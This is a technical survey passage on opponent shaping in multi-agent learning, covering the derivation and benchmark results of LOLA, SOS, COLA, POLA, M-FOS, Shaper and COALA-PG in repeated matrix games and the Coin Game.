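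In zero-sum games, the possible gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a broad family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. When their step size is well chosen, an optimizer's total gain above the value of the game grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so making the game 100 times longer cuts the gain per round to about a tenth.

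*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, illustrates this with a goalkeeper who learns from a penalty taker's past kicks. A kicker who chooses sides at random gains nothing, but one who alternates strategically can exploit the goalkeeper's adjustments. The paper proves that noise in the goalkeeper's information does not in general remove this advantage.

Outside zero-sum games, an optimizer may be unable to compute a good plan even if it knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff against a mean-based learner is within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's. Their proof uses games in which the optimizer must choose which of many opportunities to prepare before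 it can profit from them, much as it plays Top before Bottom in the example. These games have many actions, so the theorem does not rule out efficiently finding a near-best plan in small games.

Often the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs either. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that an optimizer without this knowledge can't guarantee even V against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner can keep it from finding out which game they are playing, and in one of the games the optimizer then falls short of V by a constant amount per round. If the optimizer knows enough about the learner's update rule, it can estimate the learner's payoffs during a short initial phase and then commit to a mix with a safety margin.

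Brown and colleagues reach a result more favourable to the optimizer. They show that it can eventually discover its Stackelberg strategy against any learner whose regret stays low throughout the game, provided that none of the learner's best replies is too hard to find. However, this may take exponentially many rounds. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so each new experiment may have to outweigh everything before it. If every experiment had to double the length of the history, 20 of them would take about a million rounds. In the games that Brown and colleagues use to prove this, low-swap-regret learners reveal their best replies much faster, even though they are harder to steer.

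All these results assume the learner keeps following its rule. A learner that noticed the pattern in the example could discard its old totals and play Mid immediately, and one that expected the optimizer to respond could refuse to go along, as many of the students did with the extortioners.

*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns less than its Stackelberg value, defined here by assuming that the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium. The optimizer can still secure a version of this value that lets the learners coordinate their replies through a correlated equilibrium. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) constructs algorithms that give each of several learners low swap regret and prevent an optimizer from manipulating them as a group.

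## LOLA: differentiating through the other agent's next update

A strategic player steers a learner by predicting how it will react. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) gives an ordinary gradient learner a little of this foresight. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next update, calculates how its own policy affects that update, and adjusts its step accordingly. The method began a line of research called opponent shaping, in which agents account for how their behaviour changes what others learn.

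### Deriving the update

A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent instead increases the reward it would get after the other agent has taken one more learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the slope with respect to Agent 2's parameters, and the look-ahead rate η is the step size that Agent 1 assumes Agent 2 uses. Agent 1 predicts the update a naive learner would make in Agent 2's place. Agent 2's reward depends on both policies, so Agent 1 can influence the predicted step by changing θ₁.

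Foerster and colleagues simplify this objective with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. If Agent 2's step is small,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The last term is what Agent 2's step is worth to Agent 1. The slope of the whole expression with respect to θ₁ has three parts:

| Part | Formula | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
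| Ordinary slope | ∇₁V₁ | Agent 1's policy on its own reward, if Agent 2 stays the same |
| Anticipation term | (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ | Agent 2's predicted step on Agent 1's ordinary slope |
| Shaping term | (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁ | Agent 1's policy on Agent 2's step, and through it on Agent 1's reward |

Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term because they wanted to concentrate on shaping. Substituting the formula for Δθ₂ gives their rule:

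θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The factor ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in Agent 2's policy would benefit Agent 1. The matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how each of Agent 1's parameters changes the gradient that Agent 2 follows. Their product is large for the parameters with which Agent 1 can steer Agent 2's learning to benefit itself. If Agent 2's policy doesn't affect Agent 1's return, or Agent 1's parameters don't affect Agent 2's gradient, the product is zero and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

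In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term makes agents more reciprocal. The two reactive players that started at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 and learned to defect had ordinary slopes of −0.31 for both p and q. For the same policies, the shaping term is +1.83η for p and −1.83η for q. At any look-ahead rate η above about 0.17, a LOLA agent therefore returns cooperation more often and forgives defection less often, which gives its partner more reason to cooperate. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, two steps take both players' degrees of reciprocity from 0.2 past the threshold of 1/2, where the ordinary slope also begins to favour cooperation. A third step brings them close to tit-for-tat.

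The shaping term also stops naive learners from spiralling away from equilibrium when their losses are xy and −xy. Player 1 predicts that Player 2 will raise y by ηx. A larger x makes y rise faster, which costs Player 1 more, so the shaping term adds ηx to the slope of Player 1's loss. By the same reasoning it adds ηy to Player 2's. The joint step becomes

x ← x − a(y + ηx),  y ← y + a(x − ηy).

With a step size of a = 0.1 and a look-ahead rate of 1, the new values are 0.9x − 0.1y and 0.9y + 0.1x. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the distance halves about every seven steps. For naive learners the factor is 1.01, so the distance grows.

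### Results in repeated games

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents on the same two repeated games as their naive learners:

| | Naive, exact gradients | LOLA, exact gradients | Naive, sampled | LOLA, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.17 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% | 20.0% | 66.4% |
| Matching pennies: Nash play | 0.0% | 98.8% | 13.2% | 93.2% |

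In the prisoner's dilemma, most LOLA pairs scored close to −1, the reward for full cooperation. The standard deviation across runs was 0.19 with exact gradients and 0.34 with sampled ones, which suggests that a minority of pairs still ended in or near mutual defection. Each agent learned to reciprocate because doing so changed what the other learned, even though neither was rewarded for fairness or for its partner's success.

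In matching pennies with exact gradients, LOLA reduced the standard deviation of the reward from 0.37 to 0.02. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a biased opponent would require it to become predictable itself, and that the opponent's next step would take advantage of this.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated the exact-gradient result in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, obtaining −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

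### Estimating second derivatives from play

When LOLA learns from sampled episodes, it must estimate ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is harder than estimating an ordinary policy gradient. Foerster and colleagues multiply each reward that Agent 2 receives by two factors, one for each agent. Each factor measures how a small change in that agent's parameters would have altered the probability of its moves so far. The resulting estimate is correct on average over many episodes, but it varies widely from one episode to the next.

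Deep-learning software can differentiate formulas automatically, but using it to differentiate the usual policy gradient formula twice can give the wrong second derivative. The formula treats the sampled reward as a fixed number, so the second differentiation misses some of the ways the result depends on the policy. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the true second derivative is −4 but this procedure produces −2.

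The DiCE estimator multiplies each reward by exp(τ − c). Here τ is the sum of the log probabilities of the actions that influenced the reward, and c has the same value, but the software treats it as a constant when it differentiates. The factor always equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged, but its derivatives supply the missing terms. Later versions of LOLA, called LOLA-DiCE, use this estimator.

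A correct estimator can still be noisy. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the official LOLA-DiCE code used a single random seed and that results in the prisoner's dilemma varied greatly with other seeds. In tests with ten seeds, the main problem was variance in the estimated second derivatives.

### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where cooperation takes several moves. In this version, a red agent and a blue agent share a grid that holds one coin at a time, and each new coin appears in a random place and colour. As before, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, and if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

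If agents pick up a share s of the coins in their own colour, each coin adds 1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1 to their combined score on average. Agents that take every coin they can reach have s = 1/2 and gain nothing overall. The policies were recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier moves, so an agent could learn to respond to its partner's past behaviour.

Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, which corresponds to a combined gain of 0.6 per coin out of a possible 1.

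The share fell to about 60%, or a combined gain of only 0.2 per coin, when each agent had to estimate the other's parameters. Each agent chose the parameters that made the other's observed moves most probable. This method can't recover the true parameters of a neural network, because many different settings produce the same behaviour (for instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change any output). The estimated update was therefore noisier and could be systematically wrong.

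These percentages are less reliable than the results in the repeated games. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the original program always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it at the same time. They say that bugs of this kind make the original results impossible to reproduce. In their corrected game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect, and further training was very unstable. Zhao and colleagues also used the DiCE estimator, shorter episodes and a different network, so the bug alone may not explain the difference.

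### When shaping spoils a good outcome

LOLA can also leave both agents worse off than naive learning would. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. To move smoothly they need opposite forces, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

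Both riders' slopes are 2(x + y) − 2, so naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1. These fixed points are all stable, and the riders' average loss at each of them is 0.

Suppose LOLA agents start at such a point with a look-ahead rate of 0.1. Rider 1 calculates that if it pushes one unit harder, Rider 2 will respond by easing off by 0.2. At this point, each unit that Rider 2 eases off reduces Rider 1's loss by 2, so pushing harder appears to gain 0.4. Rider 2 makes the same calculation, so both push harder and neither eases off as the other predicted.

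With both the anticipation and the shaping terms included, the slope for each rider becomes

2[(1 − 4η)(x + y) − (1 − 2η)].

At η = 0.1 this is zero when x + y = 4/3, where the average loss is (4/3)² − 4/3 = 4/9. The riders settle there, although both would be better off with less force. A lower look-ahead rate brings them closer to x + y = 1 but weakens shaping. If the riders use the same rate for their actual steps, as Letcher and colleagues assume, lowering it also slows their learning. Above a rate of 1/4, LOLA has no stable resting point in this game, and the forces grow without limit.

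Letcher and colleagues attribute the problem to timing. The shaping term is calculated as if the partner's current update responds to the change the agent is making in the same step, but the partner can't respond to that change until its next step.

Removing the shaping term and keeping the anticipation term gives LookAhead, a method Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proposed in 2010. A LookAhead agent predicts the other agent's next step from the current policies and prepares for it, but treats that step as something it can't influence. At a point where all ordinary slopes are zero, the predicted step is also zero, so LookAhead agents stay where they are.

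The following table compares the methods at a look-ahead rate of 1 in the game with losses xy and −xy, and at 0.1 in the tandem game:

| Method | Squared distance per step, xy and −xy | Final x + y, tandem | Usual outcome, repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | × 1.01 | 1 | Defection |
| LookAhead | × 0.82 | 1 | Defection |
| LOLA, original rule | × 0.82 | 1.25 | Tit-for-tat |
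| LOLA with the anticipation term | × 0.65 | 1.33 | Tit-for-tat |

Anticipating the partner's next update is enough to damp the spiral, but not to produce reciprocity. A LookAhead agent adjusts to its partner's expected move towards defection but doesn't account for the fact that it could discourage that move.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) combines the two methods. It follows g + ps, where g is LookAhead's slope, s is the shaping term, and p is a number between 0 and 1. The agents recalculate p at every step as the smaller of two limits.

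One limit on p prevents shaping from reversing LookAhead's direction. If s points at least partly the same way as g, the limit is 1. Otherwise it is the smaller of 1 and a|g|²/|s · g|, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. This keeps (g + ps) · g at or above (1 − a)|g|², so the combined step still makes progress in LookAhead's direction.

The other limit phases out shaping near a fixed point. When the length of the vector of all ordinary slopes falls below a constant b, p can be at most the square of that length. SOS agents can therefore shape each other fully far from a fixed point, but they behave more like LookAhead agents as the slopes approach zero.

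Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS agents converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. They also prove that SOS can converge only to fixed points, and that agents with random starting parameters almost surely avoid nearby strict saddles (fixed points from which some small displacements grow). The convergence theorem requires the matrix H of second derivatives to be invertible. H is not invertible in the tandem game, because the good points form a line, so the evidence for that game comes from 300 training runs. SOS averaged a loss of 0, as LookAhead would, while LOLA averaged 4/9.

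In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and had almost the same losses as LOLA agents. The convergence guarantee did not ensure this result, because settling at permanent defection would satisfy it too. Letcher and colleagues chose a small b, 0.1, to keep SOS from settling at poor fixed points. Cooperation still depends on shaping the partner before learning slows down.

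### When both agents use LOLA

A LOLA agent predicts that its partner will take a naive learning step, which is wrong if the partner is also a LOLA agent. If each agent instead predicted a LOLA step, both would be using second-order LOLA, and their predictions would again be wrong. Each further correction also requires derivatives of a higher order.

LOLA's corrections may not approach a limit as its order increases. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows this in the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1. At a point where x + y = 1, a naive rider doesn't change its force. A LOLA rider raises it by 4, a second-order LOLA rider by 12, and a third-order one by 28.

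COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly. Let f₁ and f₂ be the steps the two agents take from any pair of policies. The rules are consistent if, for every θ₁ and θ₂,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −η ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −η ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂).

Each agent then takes the best small step given the step the other will actually take, including how its own parameters affect that step. Willi and colleagues represent f₁ and f₂ with neural networks. They train the networks on randomly chosen pairs of policies to minimize the difference between the two sides of each equation, then use them to update the agents. This requires only second derivatives.

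Consistency makes learning more stable when the look-ahead rate is high. In the game with losses xy and −xy, with the look-ahead rate and step size both set to 1, LOLA with all three terms doubles the squared distance from equilibrium at every step, while the linear solution of the consistency equations multiplies it by 2/9. Willi and colleagues prove that linear consistent rules converge in this game at any look-ahead rate, and faster at higher ones, while LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1.

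In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the look-ahead rate mattered more than consistency. At a rate of 0.03, all the methods Willi and colleagues tried led to defection. At a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff with a noisy policy resembling tit-for-tat. COLA's networks satisfied the consistency equations less well here than in simpler games, so this is only an approximate test of consistent learning.

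The case for COLA is clearer in a bargaining game where player 1 can split $10 evenly or offer $2 and keep $8. Player 2 always accepts the even split but can reject the unfair one, leaving both with nothing. With low look-ahead rates, every method led to the unfair split. At a high rate, COLA was the only method that reliably led to the fair one. Its agents also swerved in Chicken, a game in which both players lose heavily if neither gives way, while SOS and LOLA with the Taylor expansion crashed. LOLA without the expansion swerved too, so the expansion's inaccuracy probably caused LOLA's crashes.

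Willi and colleagues prove that correcting LOLA's wrong model of its partner is not enough to fix its failure in the tandem game, which researchers had suspected the wrong model also caused. At a look-ahead rate of 1, they found a consistent pair of rules that moves the riders away from every stable fixed point. At any look-ahead rate, linear consistent rules let the riders stay at no more than one of these points. One consistent pair with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 takes the riders to x + y ≈ 1.17, where their average loss is 0.2. That is better than LOLA's 4/9 but worse than the 0 they would get at a stable fixed point. The timing problem that Letcher and colleagues identified remains a plausible cause, since consistent agents still expect an immediate response to changes that their partner hasn't seen.

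Willi and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim that Competitive Gradient Descent gives the limit of higher-order LOLA. They showed that it instead gives the limit of higher-order LookAhead. Like LookAhead, Competitive Gradient Descent leads to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The same policy with different parameters

Two agents that behave identically can react differently to a LOLA update, because a gradient step depends on how parameters represent the policy. Zhao and colleagues show this with memory-one policies. In the usual version, each of five parameters controls the probability of cooperating in one situation. Their altered version can still represent every policy the usual one can, but raising the parameter for CD (the agent cooperated and its partner defected) also lowers the log-odds of cooperating in the other four situations by twice as much.

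The table gives the probabilities of cooperating that agents learned using exact gradients, averaged over 20 runs with the usual c/b of 1/2.

| Method and representation | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, usual parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, altered parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
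| POLA, usual parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, altered parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

LOLA found tit-for-tat exactly with the usual parameters but not at all with the altered ones. With neural networks, it often led to defection, though it did better when cooperation was more profitable. At a c/b of 1/4, these agents cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation.

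POLA, or proximal LOLA, is Zhao and colleagues' remedy. An ordinary gradient step from v is the x that minimizes a straight-line approximation of the loss plus a penalty of |x − v|²/(2λ), where λ is the step size. This penalty measures how far the parameters move. POLA instead penalizes how much the policy changes, using a divergence D between the old and new probabilities of each action. Agent 1's new parameters are the θ₁″ that minimizes

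L₁(θ₁″, θ₂′) + β₁ D(old policy of Agent 1, new policy of Agent 1),

and Agent 1 predicts that Agent 2 will respond to θ₁″ with the θ₂′ that minimizes

L₂(θ₁″, θ₂′) + β₂ D(old policy of Agent 2, new policy of Agent 2).

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the penalties. Every term depends only on how the agents behave, so if each minimum is unique, agents with the same policies before an update will have the same policies after it, however their parameters represent them. Agents can rarely find these minima exactly, so they approximate them with many small gradient steps. With this approximation, POLA is less sensitive to the representation, though not completely independent of it.

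The improvement was large, but the policies that POLA agents learned were not always as reciprocal as tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and cooperated less than 65% of the time after a partner's defection. At a c/b of 1/2, however, a partner gains by defecting if more than half of its defections are forgiven. The test is even more lenient when cooperation brings less benefit. At the lowest benefit they tried, where c/b was 0.82, POLA agents with neural networks cooperated 49% of the time on average after a partner defected. Against this average policy, a partner that defected once would gain 0.45 immediately and lose at most about 0.3 afterwards.

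In a harder version of the game, Zhao and colleagues gave agents recurrent networks that could respond to the whole history. LOLA agents often learned to defect, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a partner that never cooperated. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward of 1/3 per step, and they did not let a constant defector exploit them. They also cooperated when they had to model each other from observed moves, although slightly less in the Coin Game. (Resistance to constant defection is a limited test, since a partner that searches ahead can still exploit POLA agents.)

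POLA is particularly useful when an agent has to model its partner, because the agent must choose how to represent the partner's policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned to reciprocate when they modelled their partner with the usual parameters or with a neural network. But when they used a version of the altered parameters, they cooperated only 23% of the time after mutual cooperation. POLA agents learned to reciprocate with all three kinds of model.

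### Costs that remain

All these methods need second derivatives, and POLA also needs a lot of simulated play. In the game with full history, each POLA update took 200 steps on the agent's own policy, and each step required two simulated steps by the partner. At 2,000 episodes per batch and three batches per step, this comes to 1.2 million simulated episodes per update. One training run in the Coin Game, on a grid of only nine squares, took about a day on a single GPU.

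The agents also need information that a real partner might not reveal. According to Lee and colleagues, LOLA, SOS, COLA and POLA all require the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, and either its parameters or a model fitted to its actions. Fitting the model can take a lot of data. In the full-history game, Zhao and colleagues let their agents observe 400,000 episodes between updates.

The benefits shrink when agents have much less data. Lee and colleagues paired copies of each method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that modelled their partner saw only 20 rounds between updates and made 50 updates in all. On a scale from 0 for the worst method in their tournament to 1 for the best, LOLA scored 0.43, POLA 0.06 and naive learning 0.03. The short training may have contributed to POLA's low score, but the result shows that POLA's success in longer experiments may not carry over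 to agents that have to learn about each other quickly.

An agent can sometimes avoid modelling all its partner's parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the same calculation to the partner's beliefs, which in its setting are few and follow a known formula. This makes the derivative easier to compute, but the agent must still know how its partner updates those beliefs.

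LOLA is also shortsighted, as *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out. A LOLA agent considers only the immediate effect of its policy on the other agent's update, so it has no reason to accept a loss now for a change that would take its partner many updates to learn. Simulating more naive steps before each update doesn't solve this. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), LOLA agents cooperated when looking a few steps ahead but tried to extort each other when looking many steps ahead.

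## Shaping the other agent over many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) overcomes LOLA's shortsightedness by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as a longer game, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is an entire episode of the ordinary game followed by the other agent's learning update. The shaper maximizes its total reward over many of these steps, so it can use the early steps to make the other agent cooperative and benefit from that cooperation later.

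If θ₁(t) and θ₂(t) are the two policies at step t, the shaper maximizes

V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + V₁(θ₁(2), θ₂(2)) + … + V₁(θ₁(T), θ₂(T)).

The shaper chooses each new θ₁, and the partner's learning rule determines each new θ₂ from the previous policies. As long as every partner learns by the same rule, the meta-game stays the same each time the shaper plays it, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the shaper. The shaper doesn't need to know the partner's payoffs or learning rule, or to compute derivatives of the partner's update.

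### M-FOS in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, M-FOS, trains a small neural network to play the meta-game. With memory-one policies, a trial runs as follows:

1. Both agents start with random policies.
2. The network reads the state, which consists of both agents' latest policies (five probabilities each).
3. It outputs its action, the five probabilities that the shaper will use in the next episode.
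4. The shaper's reward is its expected return from that episode, which the program computes exactly.
5. The partner updates its policy. A naive learner takes one gradient step.
6. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 5, an optimizer adjusts the network to raise the total reward, and a new trial begins.

Lu and colleagues tried two optimizers. One was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can change behaviour. The other was a genetic algorithm, which tests many randomly altered copies of the network and keeps the best. For each pairing they reported the better result:

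| Partner | M-FOS | Its partner | LOLA with the same partner | LOLA's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 | −1.04 | −1.15 |

M-MAML agents follow their own gradient as naive learners do, but they start from a policy learned in earlier training. That policy is close to tit-for-tat, yet M-FOS still exploits these agents. Starting as a reciprocator gives little protection to an agent that keeps learning naively.

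The naive learner's payoff of −2.14 is less than the −2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. The two agents' payoffs together imply that M-FOS cooperated in about 40% of rounds and the naive learner in about 95%. No fixed policy could achieve this against a partner that had found its best reply to that policy. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner updates one gradient step at a time, so it keeps adapting to a policy that M-FOS is about to drop.

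Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that could not lag behind, because it was given M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. Against this partner, M-FOS averaged −0.71 with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. An extortioner with a factor of 3 earns the same from a partner that always cooperates. The most any player could earn here from a partner that never accepts less than −2 is −0.5.

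M-FOS beat LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is nearly full cooperation. The contest is also uneven, because M-FOS trains against a series of new LOLA agents and can discover how they learn, while a LOLA agent never sees M-FOS's training. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* cites this asymmetry as the reason for not testing its own shaper against LOLA.

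The opening policy can matter as much as foresight. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player who drives straight at a swerving opponent gains 1 and the opponent loses 1, but if they crash, each loses 100. LOLA agents tend to drive straight after a single update. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, and when it did so against LOLA, it swerved and scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, so they must have crashed in about 86% of rounds.

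### From naive partners to copies

When two M-FOS agents train together, neither faces a fixed learning rule, because each one's network changes between trials. Neither differentiates through the other's update, so the infinite regress of higher-order LOLA doesn't arise. But they are still independent learners in the meta-game, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start.

Lu and colleagues handle this with a training schedule. An M-FOS agent meets a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise. At first λ is 1, so the agents learn a good reply to naive learners. λ then falls to 0 slowly enough that the agents keep playing almost optimally against the current mix of opponents. They borrow from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure, which selects an equilibrium by having players start from shared expectations about one another's play and adjust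 until they settle on it.

At the end of this schedule, pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. Playing naive partners first teaches the agents to extort, and extortion turns into cooperation when two such agents meet. Depending on the partners, the same method produced some of the harshest exploitation in this literature or almost perfect cooperation.

### Shaper and the trouble with the Coin Game

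A network can't easily take whole policies as input and output new ones when each policy is itself a neural network. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues therefore split M-FOS into an outer network, which reads the moves of the last episode and produces a short list of numbers, and an inner network, which uses these numbers while it plays. The inner network's memory resets every episode. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, they scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO learners.

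Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, showed that a single network can use both history, which is what has happened in the current episode, and context, which is what has happened over all episodes of the trial. An agent needs history to answer a defection and context to notice how its partner is learning. Their agent, Shaper, is a recurrent network that keeps its memory across episodes until the trial ends. They train it with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered versions of the network and move its parameters towards the versions that earn more over a whole trial.

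In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of finite length, Shaper averaged −0.1 against naive learners, who averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its partners −2.3. The Good Shepherd, an earlier shaper whose policy depends only on the previous round, averaged −1.0 and its partners −1.3. In matching pennies, Shaper won 0.9 per round, while the Good Shepherd gained nothing because a partner can neutralize any fixed policy by playing at random.

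Two further tests show what context contributes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues froze the partner's policy after two episodes, which never happened in training. Shaper switched to exploiting it and scored −0.8, while a version without context scored −1.25. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, Shaper scored 0.5 and the version without context scored 0. With 100-round episodes both scored 0.5, so a long enough history can replace context.

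Shaping looked quite different in IPD in the Matrix, a larger game in which agents with a limited field of view walk around an 8-by-8 grid and collect Cooperate and Defect coins. When one agent hits the other with a beam, they play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's probability of cooperating is the fraction of its coins that are Cooperate coins.

| Agent trained with naive learners | Its reward per episode | Naive partner's reward |
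|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

With every shaper, both agents did better than two naive learners playing each other, and some partners earned more than the agent that shaped them. Shaper influenced its partner mainly by limiting which coins it could collect, rather than by threats. Early in a trial, Shaper picked up most of the coins, especially the Defect coins, leaving its partner little except Cooperate coins. The partner was then rewarded while it was cooperating and came to prefer cooperation.

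The Coin Game turned out to be a poor test of shaping because a trained agent can grab every coin before a beginner reaches any. The beginner then learns nothing, which can look like successful shaping. Khan and colleagues found that beginners learned properly when each agent saw the grid centred on itself, and they recommend checking that a beginner can also improve against an ordinary trained agent.

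The second problem is that an agent can do well without memory, as the Good Shepherd did in the Coin Game. It scored 5.44 against its partner's −4.17, while Shaper scored 4.63 against −3.35. The current position often reveals what the players have just done. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, they almost certainly raced for a coin that has since reappeared there, so one of them was trying to take a coin of the other's colour. An agent can punish this without memory. Good results in the Coin Game are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to reciprocate over time. How far this applies to older results is uncertain, because Khan and colleagues replaced each coin with one of the same colour, whereas the version used to test LOLA chose a new colour at random.

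### Giving credit for changing a batch update

M-FOS did much worse in the grid game when trained with PPO than with evolution strategies. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* identifies an error in the policy gradient version that may be part of the reason. The error is in how much credit a move gets for its effect on the partner's learning.

A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages over them before it updates. A shaper's move in one game immediately affects the shaper's reward in that game. That game provides only 1/B of the data for the learner's update, so the move has only a small effect on the learner. But the updated learner then plays in all B games, so the small effect occurs B times.

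The paper's estimator, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), counts both effects correctly. Let b number the parallel games and l the moves over a whole trial. For the move a in game b, made after the long history h, let N be the reward still to come in the current episode of that game. Let F(b′) be the reward from all later episodes of game b′. The gradient of the shaper's average total reward is then

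E Σ_b Σ_l ∇ log π(a | h) · [ N/B + (1/B) Σ_b′ F(b′) ].

The first term in the brackets covers only game b, because a move can't affect the parallel games until the partner updates. The second term covers all the games. The contributions of individual moves are summed, because averaging them would make the shaping signal vanish in large batches.

M-FOS's rule, which the researchers reconstructed from its published code, has N where COALA-PG has N/B. Suppose there are 16 parallel games, and a cooperative move lowers the shaper's reward by 1 now but influences its partner so that the shaper earns 0.1 more in each game later. The move gains 1.6 in total and loses 1, so it is worth making. COALA-PG gives it a weight of −1/16 + 1.6/16, or about +0.04. M-FOS gives it −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and learns to avoid it. An ordinary policy gradient that treats the 16 games separately also learns to avoid it, because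 it credits the move with a later gain of only 0.1. The larger the batch, the more the present episode outweighs the shaping signal.

The error matters when agents learn from sampled play. It doesn't affect Lu and colleagues' results in the prisoner's dilemma, because they computed returns exactly. In the comparison between COALA-PG and the M-FOS rule, all agents had the same recurrent network and trained on trials of 20 episodes with ten rounds each. COALA-PG agents kept naive partners cooperative early in a trial and exploited them towards the end, while M-FOS agents defected from the start. In groups that also contained naive learners, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, while M-FOS agents defected. But when the two kinds trained together, both cooperated, scoring about 0.85 each on a scale where mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection 0.

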